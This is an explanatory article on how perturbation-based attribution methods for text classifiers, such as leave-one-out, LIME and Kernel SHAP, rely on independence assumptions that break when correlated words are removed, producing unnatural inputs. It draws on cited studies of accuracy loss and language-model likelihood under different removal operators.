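# Unrealistic inputs in perturbation-based explanations of text models: how correlated words break the independence assumption

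## How do perturbation-based explanations work, and where do they assume independence?

Perturbation-based methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by altering the input and recording how the output changes. For text models, the usual alteration is to remove words. If a classifier rates a film review as 90% likely to be positive, and removing the word "wonderful" lowers that to 40%, then "wonderful" gets a high importance score. A large part of these methods' appeal is that anyone who can submit texts and see the outputs can use them, without access to the model's internals.

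Perturbation-based explanations can reveal real faults in a model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that was not apparent from its accuracy.

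But these scores are only as reliable as the altered texts used to compute them. Words in a text depend on one another, and the standard methods mostly treat them as independent. They do this at several points in the computation, so the computation needs explaining first.

### Tokens, masks and the value of a subset

A text model takes as input a sequence of tokens $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, where each token is a word or a piece of a word. The output to explain is $f(x)$, usually the probability of one class. A mask is a row of $d$ zeros and ones, where a 1 keeps the token in that position and a 0 removes it. A text of 20 tokens has $2^{20}$ masks, a little over a million.

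A mask specifies which tokens to remove, but defining the model's input also requires a rule for what goes in their positions, called the removal operator. With that rule fixed, every subset $S$ of the tokens has a value $v(S)$, the model's output when only the tokens in $S$ remain.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 published methods for text, images and tables fit this scheme. Each method is defined by how it removes features, which model behaviour it records (such as the predicted probability or the loss), and how it summarises the many values $v(S)$ in an explanation. These choices can be combined freely, and Covert and colleagues used new combinations to create more than 60 new methods. Leave-one-out, LIME and the Shapley value, the methods that matter most for text, differ mainly in how they summarise the values.

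### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one token at a time. With $D$ for the full set of tokens, the attribution score of token $i$ is

$$a_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

This takes $d + 1$ calls to the model. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) is an early source for the idea in language processing. It covers erasing words, phrases, single word-vector dimensions and hidden units. An erasure that harms the model's decision indicates an important part of the input, while one that improves the decision indicates a part the model relies on when it should not.

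Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a probability of "positive" of 0.5 for an empty text, 0.9 for "good", 0.4 for "not" and 0.1 for "not good". Leave-one-out compares the full text only with versions that have one word removed, so "not" gets a score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and "good" gets 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. "Good" is therefore scored as a negative word. The two scores sum to −1.1, although the output changes by only −0.4 between the empty text and the full one.

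### LIME

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same 2016 paper, removes many words at once and fits a simple model to the results. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, wrote out what the default software does with a text of $d$ distinct words:

1. Draw a number $s$ uniformly from 1 to $d$. Then draw a set of $s$ words, with every set of that size equally likely, and delete all occurrences of those words. Repeat this to get $n$ altered texts (5,000 by default).
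2. Run the model on each altered text $x^{(k)}$ and record the output.
3. Give each altered text a weight for its closeness to the original. The weight depends only on the share of distinct words deleted:
$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25 \text{ by default.}$$
4. Fit a linear model to the masks by weighted ridge regression, that is, least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:
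$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi_k \Big(f(x^{(k)}) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{kj}\Big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2.$$

Here $z_{kj}$ is 1 if word $j$ remains in altered text $k$, and the coefficient $\beta_j$ is the attribution score of word $j$. The software also limits how many words it reports.

Since $s$ is uniform in the first step, the average altered text has lost about half its distinct words. Such texts still have considerable influence on the fit, despite the weights. For a text of 20 distinct words, a copy missing one word has a weight of 0.995, a copy missing ten has a weight of about 0.50, and a copy with only one word left has a weight of 0.008. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width $\nu$, which can change the sign of a word's score. In one of their examples, the score of the word "came" is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive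 above 0.2.

The weighting formula matches the code in a third-party copy of LIME's repository on uithub. The sampling matches *LIME with code*, a Korean blog post that rebuilds the procedure line by line for a newsgroup message of 51 distinct words. One of the post's nine altered copies of the message keeps only "eleceng" and "me", plus stray punctuation. The classifier gives the Christianity class a probability of 0.716 on the original message and 0.902 on that copy. The copy's weight is only 0.006, and this is one message in an unofficial reconstruction, but it gives a fair idea of the inputs the method relies on.

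LIME has since become a family of methods. The review *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) sorts the variants by the part of the procedure they modify and the problem they address.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of SHAP, a family of methods for estimating it. The score of token $i$ is its average added effect over all subsets of the other tokens:

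$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Equivalently, we can add the tokens to an empty text one at a time, record how much the output changes when token $i$ is added, and average that change over all possible orders. In the example above, "good" is added first in half the orders and raises the output by 0.4. In the other half, it is added after "not" and lowers the output by 0.3, so its Shapley value is 0.05. The value of "not" is −0.45. The two values sum to −0.4, which is the output for the full text minus the output for the empty text.

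Lundberg and Lee call that last property local accuracy. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two other requirements. Absent features must get a score of zero, and scores must be consistent, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score must not fall.

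The cost is the number of subsets, which doubles with every token. Kernel SHAP, one of the estimators in the 2017 paper, gets around this with the same kind of weighted regression as LIME but a different weight for a mask that keeps $m$ tokens:

$$\pi = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{m}\,m\,(d-m)}.$$

This weight is symmetric. With 20 tokens, a text that has lost one token and a text that has lost nineteen both get a weight of 0.05, whereas LIME's weights for them differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In the formula for $\phi_i$, every size of $S$ from 0 to $d-1$ carries an equal total weight of $1/d$, so half the weight for a token in a 20-token text falls on contexts with nine or fewer of the other nineteen tokens. Shapley scores depend on heavily stripped texts even more than LIME scores do.

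### What stands in for a removed word

All three formulas leave the removal operator open. The main options for text are these:

| Removal operator | What the model receives | Effect on the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing in place of the word | The text gets shorter and later words move up |
| Mask token | The symbol for a hidden word that BERT and similar language models met in pretraining, where their task was to guess the word | Positions stay the same |
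| Unknown-word token | The symbol for strings outside the model's vocabulary | Positions stay the same |
| Padding token or zero vector | The filler that brings short texts up to a common length, or zeros in place of the numbers that represent the word inside the network | Positions stay the same |
| Blocked attention | The word itself, but with the connections cut through which other tokens would draw on it | Positions stay the same |
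| Substitute word | Another ordinary word, drawn at random or proposed by a language model | Positions stay the same if the substitute has as many tokens |

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) notes that past evaluations of explanation methods typically either removed words or replaced them with fixed values.

LIME for text can perturb its input in more than one way. According to its documentation, the default is to delete every occurrence of a word. An option scores each position separately and replaces removed words with the made-up word "UNKWORDZ". The documentation advises using this option only for classifiers that take account of word order. The default therefore suits older models such as the newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues, which ignored word order, so deleting words could not break the grammar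 of its input. Transformers, the networks behind most current text models, do use order. ferret, a software library that wraps LIME, uses a masking strategy called "mask" by default. Two people who both report LIME scores may therefore have shown their models quite different texts.

### Three assumptions under one name

The common claim that all these methods "assume independent features" combines two assumptions about the data and one about the model. These assumptions can fail separately.

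Perturbation-based explanations make one assumption about the data when they choose masks, because they ignore which words belong together. Leave-one-out removes "New" from "New York" as readily as it removes a free-standing adverb. The Shapley formula weights a subset by its size alone. LIME's image version flips a fair coin for each patch, as the code on uithub shows, but its text version does not delete words independently. It first draws the number of words to delete, so words tend to survive or be deleted together. By Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, leaving the closeness weights aside, a given word in a text of 20 distinct words survives in 47.5% of the masks. A given pair survives in 30%, compared with about 23% if the draws were independent.

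But that figure is the same for every pair of words. Exactly one of "New" and "York" survives in 35% of the masks, the same share as for two words from opposite ends of the text. The sampling assumes that removing either word of a pair and keeping the other still leaves a sensible input, which is not true of ordinary text.

The other assumption about the data concerns what goes into the gaps. Lundberg and Lee's definition starts from the expected output given the kept tokens: average the model's output over the texts that contain those tokens, and count each text by how likely it is. To make this computable, they take the following step, with $\bar S$ for the removed positions and capital letters for random words:

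$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S} \mid x_S}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \approx \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The equality only restates the definition, while the approximation assumes independence, as Lundberg and Lee label it. The left side of the approximation draws the missing words from their distribution given the kept words (the conditional value function). The right side draws them from their overall distribution (the marginal value function). If the last word is missing from "She poured milk into her", the conditional version fills the gap with "coffee" or "tea", while the marginal version fills it with whatever is frequent in the corpus, perhaps "of" or "said". The two would be the same if words were independent, but they aren't, and researchers disagree about which one an explanation should use.

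A fixed placeholder inserts no wrong word, but it doesn't depend on context either. With a placeholder $b$, the value of a subset is $f(x_S, b)$, and $b$ is the same whatever $x_S$ is. This is the right-hand side above with the whole distribution of fillers concentrated at one point. The gaps after "She poured milk into her" and "The jury found him not" get the same symbol. Lundberg and Lee reach a similar form, $f(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}])$, by a further approximation that replaces each missing feature with its average and is exact if the features are independent and the model is linear. They note that LIME's way of removing features amounts to this. In a table of ages and incomes, an average is at least a possible entry, but words have no average, so for text $b$ is a convention. Deletion also follows a fixed rule, but it closes the gap.

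The assumption about the model is that effects add up. LIME and SHAP both present their results in the form

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i,$$

where each word contributes a fixed amount whether or not the others are there. LIME fits this form to the outputs directly, and if the model does not behave like that near the text in question, the fit is poor. The Shapley value always sums to the right total, but this does not make the model additive. The score of 0.05 for "good" is an average of +0.4 and −0.3, and the classifier in the example never changes its output by 0.05.

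The newsgroup data show that additivity can hold where the data assumptions fail. An introduction to LIME in the same repository explains a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, on a post to which it gives a 0.57 probability of atheism. LIME's scores for "Host" and "NNTP" are 0.14 and 0.12, so removing both should leave 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. The introduction reports that the forest's output was close to that. But "NNTP" and "Host" are parts of one header field, NNTP-Posting-Host, which newsgroup software writes as a unit, so a header with one part missing would not have appeared in the training data. Additivity can also fail where the data assumptions hold. "Not" and "good" could occur independently throughout a corpus, and a competent classifier would still have to interpret them together.

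For some models, explanations can be accurate even when the data assumptions are false. If the output is a weighted sum of word counts, deleting one occurrence of a word changes it by exactly that word's weight, even if the remaining text is unnatural. The theoretical guarantees for LIME cover models that are roughly this simple. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, given enough samples, LIME approximately recovers the contributions of words in a linear model and gives large scores to the decisive words in simple decision trees. Such models apply one explicit rule to any set of words, natural or not. A neural network trained on ordinary sentences has no comparable rule for incoherent text, because its training did little to determine what it should output for such text.

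## Why does masking words produce unnatural text?

The words in a sentence depend on one another. Some of these dependencies come from common usage, as with "York" after "New", and others come from grammar or meaning. Masking words without regard to these dependencies usually breaks some of them, and by default LIME draws thousands of such masks for a single explanation.

### How words constrain one another

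Fixed phrases are the clearest case. Yuret (1998), in *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction*, measured the strength of such links in bits, where a word of probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information. In a corpus of 227 million words, mostly news, "Northern" carries 12.6 bits on its own, which means that about one word in 6,200 is "Northern". But "Northern" is the word before "Ireland" 36% of the time, so next to "Ireland" it adds only 1.48 bits. The difference of 11.12 bits is the pair's pointwise mutual information, which *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (2021) describes as a common measure of the dependence between two words:

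$$\mathrm{pmi}(a,b) = \log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Pointwise mutual information is zero for independent words. A value of 11.12 bits means that two words occur together about 2,200 times as often as they would by chance.

Yuret also calculated the number of bits needed to encode a whole sentence, "The IRA is fighting British rule in Northern Ireland". It takes 99.28 bits if the words are treated as independent, but only 62.34 if each word may depend on the one before it. This ordinary sentence is therefore about 130 billion times less probable under the independence assumption than under a model that takes just the preceding word into account.

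Grammar also limits which words can appear together. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical, but only one is acceptable. Majority votes of human raters matched the intended answers 96.4% of the time. Some pairs test agreement. For example, "These casseroles disgust Kayla" is acceptable, but "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" is not. Others test argument structure, meaning what a verb allows or requires around it. For example, "disturb" can take "Mark" as its object, but "boast" can't.

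Some words depend on negation. "The truck has ever tipped over" is bad English because "ever" needs a "not", an "only" or something similar earlier in the sentence. Other languages have such words too, and *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 12,000 sentence pairs that test them in 33 languages.

The BLiMP pairs swap one word for another, so they are most relevant to random substitutes. The effect of deletion is less predictable. Deleting "casseroles" from the sentence above leaves "These disgust Kayla", which is acceptable, but deleting "disgust" leaves "These casseroles Kayla", which is not.

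Words also constrain each other across sentences. Removing "brother" from "Anna met her brother at the station. He was late." leaves "Anna met her at the station. He was late." Both sentences are still grammatical, but "her" now refers to another woman and "he" no longer refers to anyone mentioned. Yuret cites work that found that words influence the choice of other words several hundred words away, although the influence falls off exponentially with distance.

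### A language with two texts

Replacing a word independently of its context can produce text that never occurs in the language. In a toy language with only two texts, "San Francisco" and "New York", each with a probability of 0.5, "Francisco" and "York" are equally frequent in the second position. The marginal value function replaces a removed word with a draw from that position's own frequencies. If "San" is kept and the second word is replaced this way, half the results are "San Francisco" and half are "San York", which is not a text in the language.

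| Text | Probability in the language | Probability if the two words were independent |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| New York | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| San York | 0 | 0.25 |
| New Francisco | 0 | 0.25 |

The pointwise mutual information of "San" and "Francisco" is $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit, which is all the information in the second word, because the first word determines it. Sampling conditioned on "San" therefore always produces "Francisco".

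Simpler removal operators have the same problem. Deletion leaves "San" by itself, and a placeholder leaves "San" followed by a symbol, neither of which is natural text. But if a mask removes both words and the operator draws a replacement pair from the language as a unit, the result is always real text. This operator therefore produces unnatural text only when a mask splits the phrase.

The errors accumulate in longer texts. Suppose a text lists three of these cities, chosen independently, and the second word of each name is missing. If we fill each gap with a word drawn according to its overall frequency, only one text in eight has three real city names.

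In real language, "San" also precedes "Diego" and "Antonio", so a split phrase is more often improbable than impossible.

### How often LIME splits a phrase

LIME draws the number $s$ of deleted words uniformly from 1 to $d$, so it deletes $(d+1)/2$ words on average, or 10.5 when $d = 20$.

Take a two-word phrase whose words appear nowhere else in the text. For a fixed $s$, the first word survives with probability $(d-s)/d$, and the second then survives with probability $(d-s-1)/(d-1)$. The same reasoning covers the other outcomes:

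$$P(\text{whole} \mid s) = \frac{(d-s)(d-s-1)}{d(d-1)}, \qquad P(\text{gone} \mid s) = \frac{s(s-1)}{d(d-1)}, \qquad P(\text{split} \mid s) = \frac{2s(d-s)}{d(d-1)}.$$

The factor of 2 is there because either word may be the survivor. To average over $s$, we need two sums:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{d} s(s-1) = \frac{(d-1)d(d+1)}{3}, \qquad \sum_{s=1}^{d} s(d-s) = \frac{(d-1)d(d+1)}{6}.$$

Dividing by the $d$ equally likely values of $s$ gives

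$$P(\text{whole}) = \frac{d-2}{3d}, \qquad P(\text{gone}) = \frac{d+1}{3d}, \qquad P(\text{split}) = \frac{d+1}{3d}.$$

In a sentence of 20 distinct words, a two-word phrase stays whole in 30% of the samples, disappears in 35% and loses exactly one word in 35%. All three shares approach a third as the text gets longer, so masking often splits the phrase in long texts too.

Masking breaks up longer phrases more often. By Mardaoui and Garreau's formula, a phrase of $p$ words stays whole in a share $(d-p)/((p+1)d)$ of the samples. One of Yuret's examples contains the phrase "New York Stock Exchange Composite Index". In a 20-word sentence, those six words would all remain in 10% of the samples and all be removed in 15%. The other 75% would contain a fragment. Some fragments, such as "New York Stock Exchange", are still natural, so the 75% figure overstates how often masking produces unnatural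 text.

Most sentences contain several phrases that a mask can split. If a 20-word sentence has five separate two-word phrases, 83% of the samples split at least one of them.

Deleting words can even produce "San York", the impossible name from the toy language. With the sentence "He flew from San Francisco to New York", this happens whenever LIME deletes "Francisco", "to" and "New" but keeps "San" and "York". That occurs in 1.9% of its samples, or about 94 of the default 5,000.

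Such samples still influence the explanation despite LIME's closeness weights. A half-deleted copy has a weight of $\exp(-0.686) \approx 0.50$, about half that of a nearly intact copy. For a 20-word text, copies that have lost at least ten words carry 21% of the total weight. By weight, the two-word phrase is whole in 51% of the samples, gone in 13% and split in 37% (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). The weighting makes splitting slightly more prominent than it would be if all samples counted equally, because it mainly discounts copies that have lost nearly everything, and in those both words of a phrase are usually gone.

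The most extreme of these copies have no words at all. Since $s$ can equal $d$, one sample in $d$ is empty on average. This probably explains why the GitHub user smbslt3 reported, in *Excessive Duplicated Sentences in LIME Text Output*, that the most repeated sample of an eight-word sentence had no words left. At that length, about 625 of 5,000 samples would be empty. Their weight is only 0.0003, so they waste calls to the model but hardly affect the fit.

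Leave-one-out splits a phrase like "New York" every time it scores one of the phrase's words. The Shapley value of "York" is computed by comparing outputs with and without "York" for many sets of other words. Every comparison includes one text with only half the phrase, either "New" without "York" or "York" without "New", depending on whether the set contains "New".

### Four ways an altered text can go wrong

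Besides splitting phrases, masking words can make the text ungrammatical, produce impossible combinations of real words, introduce a symbol that was absent from the model's training data, or leave the text fluent but change its meaning. These faults need different remedies, and avoiding one can cause another.

Ungrammatical text is the most visible result of deletion. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, give the example "It's a masterpiece.", which becomes "It's a ." without its last word. Few finished reviews contain such a string, but whether it is unusual for a model depends on the model's training. One of the classifiers that Harbecke and Alt studied had learned to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, so its normal input included sentences like "many evidence was provided."

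Other deletions leave the grammar intact but produce nonsensical combinations of real words. Shi, Du and Fan (2020), in *An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity*, illustrate how words depend on one another with the sentence "Lincoln Park is West Seattle's major multi-purpose park". Deleting the second word gives "Lincoln is West Seattle's major multi-purpose park", which is grammatical but makes no sense because "Lincoln" now reads as the president's name. In "San York", likewise, both words are common but the combination is wrong. Shi and colleagues argue that LIME's simple model fits poorly when most of the samples it is fitted to are unrealistic. They propose keeping or removing dependent words together.

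Placeholders fill the gap in "It's a ." with something equally strange. With LIME's placeholder option, the review becomes "It's a UNKWORDZ." ELI5, another library for explaining models, also deletes words by default, and its documentation suggests a string such as "UNKN" for users who want to preserve the number of tokens. Neither string is likely to occur in a collection of film reviews. Tokenizers that work with word pieces may also split such a string into several tokens, which changes the length of the input.

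The model's own special symbols are a more natural choice of replacement. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) replaces removed words with the unknown-word token in its mathematical analysis of LIME. But a model may have a symbol in its vocabulary without having learned how to handle it. For example, BERT's pretraining data contains mask tokens, but when a classifier built on BERT is then trained on complete reviews, that training data contains none.

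The remaining fault can't be detected from the text alone. Take another BLiMP sentence, "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark". If the tokenizer separates "was" from "n't", deleting "n't" gives "Rose was disturbing Mark". This is good English, and a model's training data could easily include sentences like it, so a filter that rejects improbable text should let it through. But the new sentence asserts that Rose was disturbing Mark, rather than leaving the question open.

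Whether this is a fault depends on what we want to know. Comparing the two sentences is a good test of whether a classifier responds to negation. But it doesn't show what the classifier would do without the information in "n't", because deleting "n't" gives it the opposite information. The same deletion can also break the grammar. The example text in ELI5's *black box text classifiers*, a newsgroup post about kidney stones, includes "there isn't any medication". Deleting "n't" leaves "there is any medication", which is ungrammatical because "any" in this sense needs a negation.

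A plausible replacement is therefore not always neutral, since a word that is likely in its context can still push the model's output one way or the other. Harbecke and Alt had BERT propose replacements for "forced" in a line from a film review, "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." They drew 100 proposals and gave the resulting texts to a sentiment classifier. Of the 16 most frequent proposals, seven (including "cold" and "old") kept the probability of a negative review at 0.99 or higher, while eight (including "warm" and "wonderful") brought it below 0.08. Only "bold" gave an intermediate probability, 0.63.

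## How unusual are the perturbed texts to the model?

A text that looks broken to a reader isn't necessarily hard for a model to process. Researchers usually test this by removing words from benchmark texts and checking how often a classifier still gives the correct label. They can also measure how improbable the altered texts are under a language model, or how far a text's embedding moves, as Rychener and colleagues did in tests discussed later with phrase and sentence perturbation.

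### One missing word or half the words

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on three tasks and measured its accuracy on altered texts. SST consists of sentences from film reviews, which the model labels as positive or negative. In e-SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In MultiRC, it judges whether an answer to a question about a paragraph is correct. The losses below are in percentage points:

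| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Accuracy on intact texts | Loss with one token deleted | Loss with one token replaced by BERT | Loss on LIME's samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20 | 87.83% | 3.52 | 2.20 | 16.38 |
| e-SNLI | 24 | 90.92% | 4.92 | 4.86 | 25.74 |
| MultiRC | 299 | 69.10% | 1.10 | 0.24 | 17.85 |

Deleting one token rarely changes whether the label is correct, so Pham and colleagues question whether leave-one-out needs realistic replacements. But LIME's samples lack about half their tokens, and accuracy on them falls to 71.45% for SST and 51.25% for MultiRC, the latter barely above chance. Shapley estimates rely even more on texts with many tokens removed, so they probably have the same problem.

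But the small losses for leave-one-out don't show that its scores are correct. Accuracy changes only when the predicted label changes, whereas an attribution score is calculated from the probability. If deleting a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.60, the label stays the same, but the word gets a score of 0.39. Some of that 0.39 could be due to the broken sentence, and the accuracy test would not detect it.

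### The same words missing, with different operators

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, by Hase, Xie and Bansal, compares five removal operators. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on SNLI (the sentence pairs of e-SNLI) and SST-2 (a two-class version of SST), with ten random seeds for each combination. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy as a proxy for how unfamiliar the altered texts were.

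Blocked attention and the mask token disturbed the models least. The better of the two beat the third-best operator by up to 1.61 points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2 with BERT, and by up to 5.48 and 4.72 points with RoBERTa. Deletion, LIME's default, was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa on SST-2. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Substitute words from a language model were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator.

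The result for substitutes is surprising because they produce the most natural-looking text, but the test put them at a disadvantage. For the other four operators, Hase and colleagues masked each text in ten different ways and took the majority label. They used only one mask per text for substitution because it was too slow to repeat ten times.

The vote could make a considerable difference. With half the tokens removed, the chance that a given token is missing from all ten copies is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, so the vote uses almost all of the text. In a two-class task, if each copy independently had a 70% chance of being labeled correctly, a majority of ten (with ties broken at random) would be correct about 90% of the time. Copies of the same text are not independent, so the real advantage is smaller, but the vote may explain part of the 10-point gap. Comparisons among the other four operators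 don't have this problem.

### What a loss of accuracy can show

Accuracy can fall either because the altered text is unfamiliar to the model or because the removed words contained the answer. One e-SNLI pair is "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" and "A group of people prepare cars for racing". Without "cars" and "racing", the second sentence no longer contradicts the first, so no reader could recover the original label.

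Suppose a model has accuracy $A$ on intact texts and $A'$ on altered ones, and the best possible classifier would reach $A^*$ on the altered texts. The loss then has two parts:

$$A - A' = (A - A^*) + (A^* - A').$$

The first part is roughly the drop caused by the missing information, and the second is the drop caused by the model's failure to use the information that remains. We don't know $A^*$, so we can't tell how much of the 16.38-point drop on LIME's samples from SST comes from unfamiliarity.

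When the same words are removed, $A^*$ is about the same whether mask tokens or zero vectors replace them, so the difference of up to 10.45 points between these two operators must come from how the model handles the replacements. Deletion is slightly different because it also hides where the words were removed. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, counterfactual training, which trains a model on masked copies of its inputs, raised accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points, so unfamiliarity can account for a large part of the loss.

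Substitute words complicate the comparison because they add information. When BERT replaced "forced" with "warm" or "wonderful" in the film review that Harbecke and Alt studied, the classifier's prediction switched from negative to positive. Positive is a reasonable label for the new text, but an accuracy test that keeps the old label counts it as an error. The poor accuracy on substituted texts is therefore weak evidence that they are unfamiliar to the model.

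The one-token results of Pham and colleagues support the same conclusion. BERT's first choice for a missing word is the original word 49% of the time on SST and 59% of the time on e-SNLI. Those replacements leave the text unchanged, so the entire loss in accuracy must come from the others. If the accuracy test had the same share of unchanged texts, replacement lowered accuracy on the changed texts by about 4.3 points on SST and 12.0 on e-SNLI. Both losses are larger than the average losses from deletion (3.52 and 4.92 points). The comparison is rough, though, because the words that BERT fails to guess probably carry more information than most, and deleting them would also lower accuracy more than average.

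### How probable a language model finds the altered text

Measuring the probability of the text itself avoids the need for correct labels. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, did this for autoregressive language models, which predict each token from the ones before it. The negative log-likelihood of a text is high if such a model finds the text improbable:

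$$\mathrm{NLL}(x) = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh calculated this quantity for 200 original texts from each dataset. They classified an altered text as off-distribution if its value was above the 99th percentile of the original texts, so about 1% of original texts would also exceed the threshold.

They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a Google model with two billion parameters. One was fine-tuned on the dataset in question, and the other was the general version trained to follow instructions. For each text, they altered the tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, from 10% to 50% of the total. The table gives the share of SST-2 texts that counted as off-distribution, as a range over six attribution methods:

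| What replaced the tokens | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–83.8% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–3.4% | 97.3–100% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–99.5% |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Words chosen by a separate editor model | 0.4–2.4% | 0.7–10.9% |

For the instruction-tuned model, nearly every text with a placeholder was off-distribution. The results were similar on AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. Hase and colleagues found the opposite for BERT and RoBERTa, where the mask token was one of the mildest operators. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on text with mask tokens, whereas models that predict the next word are trained on ordinary text, which rarely contains them. A removal operator that suits one kind of model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

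How unusual a text is to the model also depends on which words are deleted. Deleting the tokens that Kernel SHAP ranked highest made 81.4% of texts off-distribution for the instruction-tuned model, compared with 19.9% when the same share of tokens was deleted by gradient norm. Gradient norm ranks tokens by how strongly the output responds to small changes in their vectors.

Likelihood doesn't fully separate unfamiliarity from missing information either. Blocking attention leaves the text unchanged, so its effect on likelihood comes from predicting words without part of their context. If attention to "San" is blocked, the model will correctly assign "Francisco" a lower probability, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean the model is processing the input badly.

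The fine-tuned model's low rates are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh see them as a sign of resilience, citing Chen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to changes that don't affect the label. But the model may instead have become worse at telling ordinary text from broken text. With mask tokens, at most 0.5% of the altered reviews crossed the threshold, compared with about 1% of intact ones. Reviews full of mask tokens seem unlikely to be more normal than real reviews, so the low rates are weak evidence that the classifier handles masked text properly.

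### Testing attribution methods with an editor

Texts rewritten by the editor model were rarely off-distribution for either version of Gemma, so Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used them to test attribution methods. The editor is a language model that they fine-tuned to fill gaps in a way that fits a given label. The test has three steps:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest.
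2. Have the editor fill the gaps with words that fit the classifier's second-choice label.
3. If the classifier's answer doesn't change, mask another 10% and try again, up to a limit of 50%.

A method that needs fewer masked tokens to change the answer counts as more faithful. These are some of the results for the fine-tuned model on SST-2 with the smallest of three editors:

| Ranking of tokens | Average share masked | Texts whose label changed |
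|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 67.5% |
| Leave-one-out (zero vector) | 35.5% | 56.5% |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1% | 22.0% |
| Random | 44.6% | 22.5% |

Kernel SHAP was no better than a random ranking here. We would expect this if heavily stripped texts produce poor scores, because Kernel SHAP depends on them and leave-one-out does not. But the methods also differ in other ways. For example, Kernel SHAP estimates its scores from a random sample of masks, so they could be noisy even if every altered text were natural.

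Attribution methods were generally less effective on the instruction-tuned model. On SST-2, leave-one-out needed 40.8% of the tokens, compared with 44.8% for a random ranking, and on AG-News no method consistently beat random. The choice of replacement also affected how the methods ranked on this model. The rankings agreed well across the three editors, but the correlations were low when the replacement was deletion, a placeholder or blocked attention. On the fine-tuned model, all the replacements gave similar rankings.

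The editor test can also mislead, because new words in the chosen positions can change the label even if the old words weren't responsible for it. For example, changing "very good" to "not good" reverses the sentiment, even though "very" contributed little to the original label. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier.

### Do current large language models cope better with broken text?

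Newer models might handle damaged text better than Gemma-2b, a small model from 2024. The evidence is mixed and consists mostly of accuracy measurements.

Programming tasks give the most favourable results. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), deleting words from the task descriptions barely affected performance at first. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash even improved by 2 to 4 points after several rounds of deletion. Performance collapsed only when at least 80% of the words were gone. The paper's explanation is that function names and similar cues remained in the prompt and were enough to identify the standard solution.

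On other tasks, accuracy falls steadily as the damage increases. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science, common-sense and reading-comprehension questions. They damaged between 10% and 100% of part of each prompt and left the answer choices intact. Deleting words or replacing them with function words such as "the" did the most harm, followed by scrambling the letters inside words and then inserting irrelevant sentences. Perturbation-based explanations mostly use deletion or replacement, the kinds of damage that these models tolerate worst.

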